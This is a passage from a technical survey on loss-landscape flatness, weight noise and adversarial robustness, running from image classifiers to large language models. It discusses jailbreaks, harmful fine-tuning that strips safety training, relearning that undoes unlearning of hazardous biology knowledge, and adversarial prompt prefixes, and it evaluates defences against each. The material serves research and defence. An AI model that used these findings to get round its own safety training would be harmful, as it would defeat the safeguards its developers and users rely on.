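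Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, defined both kinds of rise for the robust loss. Their average-case measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{w+u}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)$$

which requires a new attack for every draw of the noise. They warn that one cannot expect flatness of the clean loss to correlate with robustness.

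### The scaling problem

Let a network with two weights compute $f = abx$, with squared error $\frac{1}{2}(abx-y)^2$ and a single training example $x = y = 1$. Any weights with $ab = 1$ fit it perfectly, and the Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

with trace $a^2+b^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they have exactly the same adversarial examples. But their Hessian traces are 2 and about 100, and noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ raises the loss by 0.0001 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The largest eigenvalue doesn't help either, because the other eigenvalue is zero and the largest therefore equals the trace. With weights $(c, 1/c)$ and a large enough $c$, the same function can look as sharp as one likes.

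Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made this criticism of flatness measures in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Stutz and colleagues showed the effect in a real network. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of their adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 1,990. Scaling the network up by a factor of two reduced it to 505, and scaling it down by two increased it to 7,936, both close to the expected factor of four. Robustness stayed the same. They also found no correlation between this eigenvalue and adversarial robustness across their networks.

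The usual remedy is to scale the perturbation with the weights. If noise multiplies $a$ and $b$ by random factors, the noisy output depends on the weights only through their product $ab$, so both settings above are equally flat. Stutz and colleagues limit the noise in each layer to a fraction of the length of that layer's weight vector.

Relative flatness does the same by multiplying a layer's Hessian trace by the squared length of its weights. For the layer with weight $a$, the product is $a^2b^2 = 1$ in both cases.

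### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory gives a reason to expect networks that tolerate weight noise to generalise. If a network works equally well for all weights within some range, training only has to set the weights to within that range, which leaves less room for memorising individual images.

One such bound, which Jin and colleagues take from Neyshabur and colleagues as the starting point of *S2O*, applies to a network that uses its plain weights at prediction. It assumes that at least half of all noise draws change every score by less than $\gamma/4$, whatever the input. Then, with probability $1-q$,

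$$\text{error on new images} \le \text{margin error on training images} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(6n/q)}{n-1}}$$

The margin error is the share of the $n$ training images on which the correct class leads by no more than $\gamma$. KL is the divergence between the noisy weights and a prior distribution chosen without seeing the data. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the prior has mean zero, then $\mathrm{KL} = \|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$. A network with the same $\|w\|$ that tolerates twice as much noise has a quarter of the divergence.

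Like the earlier PAC-Bayes bound, this one gives no useful guarantee for large networks. For example, if the ResNet-18's weight vector has twice the norm of the noise vector, the last term is about 85.

Robust versions of the bound replace both errors with errors under attack. In a version by Xiao and colleagues, the only other change is that the length of the input increases from $B$ to $B+\epsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image of length 28 and the usual pixel limit of 8/255, the attack has length at most 1.7, so the complexity term grows by about 6%.

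Nearly all the difference between a fragile and a robust network is therefore in the training error under attack. These bounds limit how much robustness a network loses between training and test images, but they don't imply that it had any on the training images. An ordinary network that fails under attack on every training image can also fail on every new image and still satisfy the bound, however flat its minimum. The bounds also depend on the error under the strongest possible attack on each training image, which PGD can only underestimate.

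The robust bounds before *S2O* assume independent noise on each weight. Jin and colleagues, who extended their 2022 conference paper in March 2026, allow correlated noise. Their bound contains the term $-\ln\det R_l$ for each layer, where $R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise, and terms that grow with the largest eigenvalues of related matrices. For two weights with correlation $r$, the determinant is $1-r^2$, so this term is 0 without correlation and 1.66 at $r=0.9$. All these terms are smallest when the noise is uncorrelated. Allowing correlated noise therefore adds a penalty to the bound instead of tightening it, and Jin and colleagues turn this penalty into a training method.

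They estimate the correlations from the inverse of the Hessian. To save time they use only the last layer, and within it only the part that depends on the features entering that layer. The program thus penalises correlations in the inverse covariance matrix of those features, for clean and adversarial images, and adds no noise to the weights. It lengthens training by about 20%. These are their results for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

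| Penalty strength | PGD-20, training images | PGD-20, test images | Gap | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.6 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 62.0% | 53.8% | 8.2 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.5% | 55.1% | 6.4 | 48.3% |
| 0.2 | 60.3% | 54.6% | 5.7 | 47.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.4% | 54.2% | 5.1 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.4% | 52.9% | 5.5 | 46.7% |

The penalty reduces the gap, which is the quantity the bound concerns. But at a strength of 0.3, where the gap is smallest, AutoAttack accuracy is lower than with no penalty.

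On a WideResNet, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.7% to 54.1% with TRADES but lowered it from 56.2% to 55.9% with TRADES and AWP. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a million synthetic images, the gain was only 0.4 points (61.0% to 61.4%), though the fine-tuning lasted just five epochs.

### Flatness across training methods

Stutz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that flatness and robustness are correlated. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training, by default for 150 epochs without early stopping. They measured robust loss on 1,000 test images with 20 PGD steps and ten restarts, and robust accuracy with AutoAttack. They measured flatness by how much the robust loss rose when they perturbed the weights. For the average rise, they used ten random perturbations, limited in each layer to half the length of that layer's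 weights. For the worst-case rise, they used a limit about 670 times smaller and searched jointly for the most harmful weight and image perturbations.

The table shows seven of the methods. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat minima, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. The flatness figures are for the networks at the end of training.

| Training method | Average rise | Worst-case rise | Robust accuracy, end of training | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
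|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| SiLU | 1.71 | 4.20 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Across all their networks, the correlation with robust loss was 0.85 for the average rise but only 0.54 for the worst-case rise. The weaker worst-case correlation is surprising given the success of AWP's worst-case perturbations, but Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen limit and so harder to compare between methods. Flatness also tracked robustness within a single training run, with the minimum becoming sharper by both measures as robust overfitting set in. Networks from RobustBench, which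 had other architectures and used early stopping, were flatter and more robust.

### Correlation or cause

Much of this correlation comes from robust overfitting. Across the 19 methods in the main table of Stutz and colleagues, the average rise has a correlation of 0.66 with robust error at the end of training. The same flatness figures have a correlation of about zero with the robust error that each method reaches with early stopping. Flatness at the end of training thus reflects how badly a method has overfitted and does not predict how robust it could have been at its best epoch.

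Confidence also contributes, since a network that is less confident in its wrong answers has a lower robust loss and usually a smaller rise in that loss. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, but overfitted networks reach about 4 because they are confidently wrong. Stutz and colleagues note that above 2.3, lowering the loss has little effect on robust accuracy. Label smoothing, for example, nearly halves the average rise in loss but adds only 1.6 points of robust accuracy.

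Making the minimum flatter on purpose is a better test of whether flatness causes robustness. AWP and Entropy-SGD both do this, and both improve on plain adversarial training at the end of training. But with early stopping, AWP is one point better than plain adversarial training and Entropy-SGD is 2.3 points worse, even though Entropy-SGD has the smallest average rise of all 19 methods. Entropy-SGD resists attack on only 54% of its training images, so it has little robustness to carry over to test images.

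In *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025) found cases in which sharper networks were more robust. They compared centralised training, in which several computers update one shared network, with decentralised training, in which each computer has its own copy and averages it with its neighbours' copies. With large batches and strong attacks, the decentralised networks were sometimes sharper than the centralised ones but had higher clean and robust accuracy. Cao and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to better optimisation, because centralised training did worse at minimising the training loss.

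Flatness therefore seems to help mainly by limiting robust overfitting, provided the network still fits its adversarial training examples.

### Matching input changes with weight changes

There is also a direct mathematical connection between the two kinds of tolerance. A linear layer computes $Wx$, so a change $\delta$ to its input changes the output by $W\delta$. The weight change $V = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ has the same effect:

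$$(W+V)x = Wx + W\delta\,\frac{x^\top x}{\|x\|^2} = W(x+\delta)$$

Every permitted attack on the input therefore has a small matching weight change, $V$. For a CIFAR-10 image of length 28 and an attack limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the length of $V$ is at most 6% of the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If the loss on each individual image stayed low for all weight changes up to that size, no permitted attack on the layer's input could raise it much.

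Random noise is a poor test of this condition. Suppose a neuron has 3,072 inputs and Gaussian weights with the usual initial variance of 2/3,072. An attack that changes each input by at most 8/255 can shift the neuron's output by about 2. A weight change of length 0.07 in the direction of the image $x$ produces the same shift.

A noise vector with $\sigma = 0.01$ is almost eight times as long, at 0.55, but its component along $x$ is typically only 0.01, and the other 3,071 directions have no effect on this image. The noise therefore shifts the output by about 0.28, as in the earlier linear-layer example. To match the attack, the component along $x$ would have to be seven standard deviations from the mean, with the right sign, which happens about once in a trillion draws.

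SAM's perturbation is much closer to an attack. For a single image, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $g x^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. This has the same form as $V$, with $g$ in place of $W\delta$. SAM therefore pushes the output in the direction that raises the loss fastest, as an attacker would if the layer allowed it.

But an attacker chooses a separate $\delta$ for each image, while all images share the same weights. The $V$ that imitates an attack on $x$ changes the output for another image $x_2$ by $W\delta\,(x^\top x_2)/\|x\|^2$, which is zero if $x$ and $x_2$ are perpendicular. So the average loss over 1,000 images could barely rise even though the model fails completely on one of them. This is a reason to distrust flatness of the average loss as a guarantee against attacks on individual images.

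Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the correspondence to whole networks. They show that for input changes up to length $\gamma$, matching weight changes exist within a radius of

$$\gamma\,\max_x \frac{\sigma^{x}_{\max}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma^x_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the output's derivatives with respect to the input and $\sigma^\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest with respect to the weights. The smallest singular value can be close to zero, in which case the radius is enormous. The result also requires low loss throughout that region, a much stronger condition than a low average under random noise. Yoo and Yoon mainly use the opposite direction of the argument, to explain why training on altered images can lead to flatter minima.

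### Robustness from SAM alone

If worst-case weight changes resemble attacks, SAM should provide some robustness even without adversarial examples. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that it does. They trained PreAct ResNet-18s and attacked them with ten PGD steps, using limits far below the usual 8/255. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

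| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, pixel limit 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

Stronger SAM perturbations give more robustness without lowering clean accuracy. But accuracy under attack falls from 56.1% to 15.6% when the attack's perturbation limit doubles from 1/255 to 2/255, so at 8/255 it would almost certainly be close to zero.

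Wei and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. The CIFAR-10 results give this limited support. Compared with the stronger SAM setting, very mild adversarial training has 0.2 points lower clean accuracy but 26 points higher robust accuracy against perturbations of size 1/255. SAM's advantage there is that it needs less compute. The case for SAM is better on CIFAR-100, where the same mild adversarial training has 3.9 points lower clean accuracy than SAM.

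Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, repeated the comparison with AutoAttack and a Euclidean limit of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8%, compared with 79.5% for adversarial training. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAM raised it from 2.5% to 10.3%. Their most striking increase, from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, is measured against a network trained with Adam. Ordinary gradient descent, the natural baseline for SAM, reached 11.4%. Their tables also list one SAM network at both 47.8% and 57.8%, probably a typing error.

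Both papers explain the effect with a toy classifier. One input feature has the correct sign with probability $p$, and a small attack can't flip it. The other $d$ features are weak, each with mean $\eta$ in the direction of the correct label, and an attack of size $\epsilon$ reduces that mean to $\eta - \epsilon$. Ordinary training gives the first feature a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))/2\eta$ relative to the others. Adversarial training replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$, so training against an attack half the size of $\eta$ doubles this weight.

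According to Wei and colleagues, SAM multiplies the weight by about $1+\frac{2}{3}\rho^2$. Their proof mistakenly replaces a factor $e^{-w^2/2d}$ with $e^{-w^2}$. With the correct factor, SAM multiplies the weight by about $1+\rho^2/3d$. For 100 weak features and $\rho = 1$, this is an increase of 0.3%, compared with 67% under the published formula. SAM still favours the robust feature in this model, but far too weakly to explain the experimental results.

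### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tried to turn the connection between inputs and weights into a guarantee. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026. They apply relative flatness to the final layer of a classifier, which turns the features $\phi$ of an image into scores with a weight matrix $w$. With cross-entropy, the measure for one image is

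$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. They call it relative sharpness, since large values mean a sharp loss.

An attack that moves the features by a fraction $\Delta$ of their length has the same effect as a change of relative size $\Delta$ in the final layer's weights. Expanding the loss in that weight change gives

$$\text{rise in loss} \le \Delta\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w L\| + \frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\kappa + \text{remainder}$$

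Walter and colleagues then drop the first term, on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum. If the features change at most $K$ times as fast as the input, for some fixed $K$, the rest of the formula gives a certified radius within which no attack can raise the loss by more than a chosen amount. A lower $\kappa$ gives a larger radius, up to a limit set by the remainder. They conclude from this that flatness implies local but not global robustness.

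In one experiment, the final layer's weights were multiplied by a factor $s$ after ordinary training. Larger factors made the network flatter, and the loss then stayed nearly constant for longer along the path of a weak attack before rising abruptly. This flat stretch, called a basin, was wider around images with lower relative sharpness.

Multiplying all the scores by a positive factor $s$ doesn't change any prediction, so it doesn't change the true robust accuracy either. With two classes, if the correct one leads by $m$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-sm})$. For large $s$ this is almost zero while $m$ is positive and rises steeply once $m$ is negative, so the edge of the basin is the decision boundary. For a lead of 2, raising $s$ from 1 to 5 reduces the curvature $\kappa$ by a factor of about 90 without moving that boundary. The scaling experiments show how flatness affects the loss near an image,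 but also that a network can become much flatter without resisting any more attacks.

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness at each step of a ten-step PGD attack with the usual limit of 8/255. It rose until the image crossed the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which the researchers call the "Uncanny Valley".

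This happens because the formula for $\kappa$ doesn't contain the correct label. As in the curvature penalty for cross-entropy, the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is largest when the network is undecided and small when it is confident, whether its answer is right or wrong. Low sharpness at the final layer therefore mostly indicates confidence, and an attacker can make the network confident in a wrong answer.

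### A counterexample to the certificate

The certificate itself is wrong. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that at a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient over all the images is zero. The gradients of individual images can cancel without each being zero, and a certificate for one image needs that image's own gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient for a single image never reaches zero at finite weights unless its features are all zero.

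Opazo's counterexample has two classes, one feature and three training examples, all at $x = 1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The loss is lowest when the network assigns probability 2/3 to label 1, for example with weights 0 and $\ln 2$. For an example with label 1, lowering $x$ to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232. The certificate's formula gives an upper bound of 0.000011 on this rise, which is more than 210 times too low. If the permitted rise is 0.0001, the certified radius is 0.03, but a change of only 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times that amount.

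The error is also large in trained networks. Opazo moved the final-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets, on 2,048 test images each, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every image and network. At 0.1%, the omitted first-order term was typically about ten times the curvature term.

A separate problem is that $\kappa$ still depends on how one writes down the network. Adding the same number to all the class scores doesn't affect the probabilities, so adding the same vector to every row of $w$ leaves the classifier unchanged but changes $\|w\|^2$. In the counterexample, the weights 0 and 0.69 give the same predictions as 10 and 10.69, but $\kappa$ is more than 400 times larger for the second pair. By itself, this makes the certified radius smaller than necessary but still valid.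 Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity.

Opazo's repaired bound puts back the first-order term and uses only differences between rows. For a change $d$ in the features,

$$\text{rise in loss} \le \|d\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient of that image's loss with respect to its features and $D$ is the largest distance between two rows of $w$. If the permitted rise is $\tau$, the certified radius in feature space is

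$$\frac{2\tau}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + D^2\tau/2}}$$

In the counterexample with $\tau = 0.0001$, this gives a radius of 0.00043, about 70 times smaller than the false radius. For a small $\tau$, the radius is roughly $\tau/\|g\|$, so it depends on the slope of the loss and hardly at all on the curvature.

The repaired bound held in all 71,680 of Opazo's tests, which changed only the features. It was nearly exact for very small changes, but typically 38 times too high for changes of 1% of the features' length. Certifying robustness to changes in the image also requires dividing the radius by $K$, the limit on how fast the features can change with the input. A reliable value of $K$ is hard to get for a deep network.

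The ambiguity in $\kappa$ also affects experiments that use it in training to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo took pairs of networks with the same predictions but values of $\kappa$ that differed by a factor of 100, and gave each network one update with $\kappa$ in the training objective. The predictions then diverged in all 45 pairs. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, training that rewarded a high $\kappa$ lowered test accuracy by 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the reward and changed the optimiser settings. Training can change $\kappa$ in ways unrelated to the sharpness of the function, so the drop in accuracy may not be evidence that sharpness does harm.

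Several of Walter and colleagues' findings still hold. Their inequality is sound as long as it keeps the first-order term, since low curvature alone does not guarantee even local robustness. Their measurements of the basins don't depend on the certificate. Around a confidently correct prediction, the slope and the curvature both shrink as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so the loss is flat nearby.

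The finding that adversarial examples sit in flat regions also holds despite the ambiguity in $\|w\|^2$. The weights stay fixed during an attack, so the ambiguity multiplies the whole sharpness curve by a constant and doesn't change where it peaks or the proportion by which it falls. Sharpness falls because the network grows more confident in the wrong class.

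## Weight noise in large language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives it general abilities, and fine-tuning on smaller sets of examples then adapts it. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

An attacker can try to get past a model's safety training by altering the prompt, which is called a jailbreak. Prompts have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit for images, because a reworded or much longer prompt is still a valid input. If the developer publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service, an attacker can also fine-tune the model. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) contrasts jailbreaks, which interfere only while the model is running, with harmful fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A few harmful examples in the fine-tuning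 data can undo a model's safety training.

Tolerance of weight changes is at best an indirect defence against altered prompts, as it is against altered images. It is much closer to what a defender needs against fine-tuning, because that attack changes the weights directly. But fine-tuning follows a gradient, so tolerance of random noise may be weak evidence that a model can resist it.

### The basin

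In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights of trained language models and tested the models on basic language ability, mathematics, coding and safety. Performance stayed nearly constant up to a threshold noise scale and then collapsed. They call the region inside the threshold a basin.

Pre-training creates a basin for basic abilities, and fine-tuning creates smaller ones inside it for specific abilities such as safety. A change to the weights can therefore remove a model's safety training but leave it fluent. The version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, adds that larger models tolerate more random noise.

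In worst-case directions, by contrast, the loss landscape is consistently sharp. Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as it stays inside the basin. This argument does not cover harmful fine-tuning, which follows the gradient of a loss that rewards harmful answers. That gradient is much closer to a worst-case direction than to a random one.

### What the theorem guarantees

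Chen and colleagues also use the basin to limit how much of an ability any fine-tuning can remove. Their tool is randomised smoothing, which researchers normally apply to a network's input. Let $J(w)$ be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and let $\bar J(w) = \mathbb{E}_u[J(w+u)]$ be its average over Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$. In the standard form of the result, a change $v$ to the weights leaves

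$$\bar J(w+v) \ge \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar J(w)\big) - \frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

The assumptions are that the score lies between 0 and 1 and that the noise is independent, with the same scale on every weight. The score need not be smooth, and $v$ can be any change, including one that an attacker chose.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy weights, one centred on $w$ and the other on $w+v$. If $v$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the distributions overlap almost completely, so their average scores can't differ much. The drop is largest when the score is 1 on one side of a plane perpendicular to $v$ and 0 on the other, and this case gives the formula.

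Suppose the noisy model refuses 90% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning that moves the weights by a distance $\sigma$, the noisy model still refuses at least 61%. At $2\sigma$ the guarantee falls to 24%.

These distances are tiny compared with a typical noise vector, which has length $\sigma\sqrt{d} \approx 84{,}000\,\sigma$ in a model with seven billion weights. The model may tolerate random changes of that length, but the theorem's guarantee covers chosen changes only up to a few $\sigma$. The fine-tuning runs that Chen and colleagues list moved the weights beyond the guaranteed radius, so the theorem doesn't explain why any of those models kept their abilities.

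Even with a larger basin, a second gap would remain, because the theorem bounds the score of the noisy model, whereas people normally run the plain weights. Nearly every noise draw lands about $84{,}000\,\sigma$ from the plain weights, so the average score over draws could stay high even if the plain weights scored zero. A company that hosts the model could add noise each time the model answers, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights has no reason to do so.

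### Pre-training for a larger basin

Chen and colleagues used Gaussian weight noise to pre-train a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights. They compared it with the same network trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and with SAM. The noise reduced forgetting after fine-tuning, but its advantage appeared mainly when fine-tuning moved the weights a long way.

This is evidence that random noise can make abilities more durable in a small language model. The experiment did not test safety training, since it measured neither harmful fine-tuning nor jailbreaks. The paper also gives different noise scales in its main text and appendix, so it is hard to tell how much noise produced the benefit.

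*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found a similar benefit from worst-case perturbation. The study pre-trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens, using either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. At equal performance on the new task, the SAM models had lost less of their ability to predict the original text. A better starting point does not explain this, because their pre-training loss was similar or slightly worse. The study used Gaussian noise only to measure how sensitive each pre-trained model was to changes in its weights.

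### Random and worst-case perturbation in unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The usual objective combines a forget loss, which is low when the model can no longer produce the unwanted material, with a retain loss, which penalises damage to the model's other abilities. Fine-tuning on a little of the removed material often brings the knowledge back.

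Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat this as a min-max problem, as adversarial training does, with the attack on the weights instead of the input:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L_{\text{forget}}(w+v) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

A sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) step approximately solves the inner maximization over weight perturbations. A comparison version replaces the maximum with an average over Gaussian noise. This comparison is the most direct test of random against worst-case weight perturbation in a language model.

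They applied both to negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that trains the model away from the unwanted text, and removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model with seven billion weights. The table restates their results as accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that knowledge, where lower is better and guessing gives 25%. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, before relearning.

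| Added to unlearning | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | 60 texts, one pass | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| Random noise | 26% | 35% | 58% | 59% | 41% |
| SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% | 42% |
| Weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 57% | 60% | 46% |

Random noise helps in every test, but SAM usually helps more. The difference is largest after three passes over 20 texts, where accuracy is 22 points lower with SAM than with plain unlearning, but only 5 points lower with noise. After one pass over 40 texts, accuracy is 50% with either SAM or noise, compared with 61% for plain unlearning.

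Noise also takes more computation than SAM. Fan and colleagues draw three noise samples per step, which requires three gradients of the forget loss, while SAM requires two. Weight averaging adds almost no computation, does about as well as noise overall, and preserves more of the model's general knowledge.

SAM's protection also fades as relearning continues. Walter and colleagues describe a similar limit in flat classifiers, which are robust locally but not globally. On a separate benchmark, Fan and colleagues made a model unlearn passages from the Harry Potter books and from BBC news articles. After relearning, the score for verbatim recall of the books was 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it, compared with 99.6 for the original model. For the news articles, the scores were 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it, compared with 58.3 for the original model, so most of the recall returned even with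 SAM.

The results also depend on the unlearning method. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, kept MMLU accuracy at 57%. But relearning on 20 texts raised the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions to 61%, or 58% when SAM was added. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU is easier to undo because it changes only three layers, while relearning can change all of them. The most durable removal in these experiments therefore came with a considerable loss of general knowledge.

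### Noise from the optimiser

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, change the optimiser and leave the unlearning objective alone. They find that less precise optimisers often make the removal harder to undo. One kind, zeroth-order optimisation, never computes a gradient. A common version draws a random direction $u$ with standard deviation 1 for each weight and estimates the gradient from two values of the loss:

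$$\hat g = \frac{L(w+\mu u) - L(w-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

The average of this estimate over $u$ is exactly the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_u[L(w+\mu u)]$, the loss under weight noise of scale $\mu$. Zeroth-order optimisation is therefore a form of training with weight noise, and Lang and colleagues use this link to randomised smoothing to explain its robustness. Each update is very imprecise, however. Even if the loss were linear, the error in a single estimate would typically be about $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the gradient, or 84,000 times for seven billion weights.

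Lang and colleagues report that zeroth-order methods resist relearning and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits) but remove the unwanted knowledge less precisely. They therefore combine these methods with ordinary gradient steps.

Smoothing can't be the whole explanation for Lang and colleagues' results. In one comparison, they trained models to unlearn the books and news articles with four optimisers, then stored the weights in 4 bits. A version of the Adam optimiser that reduces each update to its sign preserved far more of the unlearning than ordinary Adam, although taking the sign adds no random noise. Sophia, which uses second derivatives, preserved the least. Rounding can erase any change smaller than the rounding step, so an optimiser might do well on this test because it moves the weights further. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a higher learning rate alone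 made unlearning more robust to quantisation.

### Noise that damages the network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use noise for nearly the opposite purpose, to destroy information that unlearning leaves in the weights. The noise therefore has to be large enough to break the model.

Their motivation is an experiment on small models that had learned both English and Korean. They trained one to give the same outputs as a model that had never seen Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. When fine-tuned on Korean, it still regained the language much faster than the model that had never seen Korean learned it. A randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how they respond to fine-tuning.

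Starting from random weights is expensive, so their method, UNDO, starts part of the way there. It first applies ordinary unlearning, then replaces the weights with

$$w' = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a fresh random initialisation. Finally, it trains the damaged model to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their main experiments, and $\alpha = 0.5$, the new weights are half the old ones plus 5% of a random initialisation. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning harder but the repair more expensive.

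At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but it used 60–80% of the computation and needed labels for 0.01% of the pre-training data. It also substantially outperformed SAM. On the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, UNDO lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88%.

In UNDO, damaging the weights matters more than doing so randomly. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work, so UNDO's success isn't evidence that noise helps by finding flatter minima.

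### Making safety training last

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that quantisation, weight noise and activation noise can all weaken a language model's safety training. It proposes finishing safety training with zeroth-order updates, restricted to the layers that matter most for robustness. The tests cover accidental damage, so a model that passes them could still become unsafe if someone fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

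Defences against harmful fine-tuning mostly use chosen weight perturbations rather than random ones. *Antibody* (2026) adds harmful examples to safety training and measures how far a nearby change to the weights could lower the loss on those examples. It then moves the model to a region where that loss is flat, so that harmful examples should produce only small gradients in later fine-tuning and have little influence on the weights. Unlike the usual search for flat minima, this method flattens a loss that the defender wants to keep high.

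*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines a method of this kind, which weakens harmful gradients, with perturbations of the model's internal representations of text. Both act during safety training, so the provider doesn't need access to the data a customer will later use. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) adds SAM to unlearning for models that handle images and text, again to resist relearning.

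*Panacea* (2025) instead adds a perturbation to the weights after the customer's fine-tuning, computed separately for each model. Across four fine-tuning tasks, this lowered scores for harmful behaviour by 4.3 to 24.2 percentage points, with little effect on task performance. The defence suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and then hosts them. It can't protect published weights, because an attacker who fine-tunes them can leave the perturbation out.

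### Altered prompts

All the gains so far concern altered weights and don't establish that a model resists altered prompts. Chen and colleagues extend their theorem to changes in the input, but call that part of the argument heuristic.

The matching weight change in the previous section may not carry over to language models, partly because it imitates an attack on a single input vector, whereas a prompt is a sequence of vectors that all pass through the same weights. If an attack shifts each vector differently, one weight change has to reproduce every shift, which may require a much larger change or be impossible. Attacks that add tokens are even harder to imitate, because they add new vectors instead of shifting existing ones.

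Fan and colleagues provide direct evidence by testing their unlearned models on prompts with automatically generated adversarial prefixes. These prefixes recovered much of the hazardous knowledge after plain unlearning, but none after unlearning with SAM or random noise. Noise did as well as SAM here, unlike in the relearning tests.

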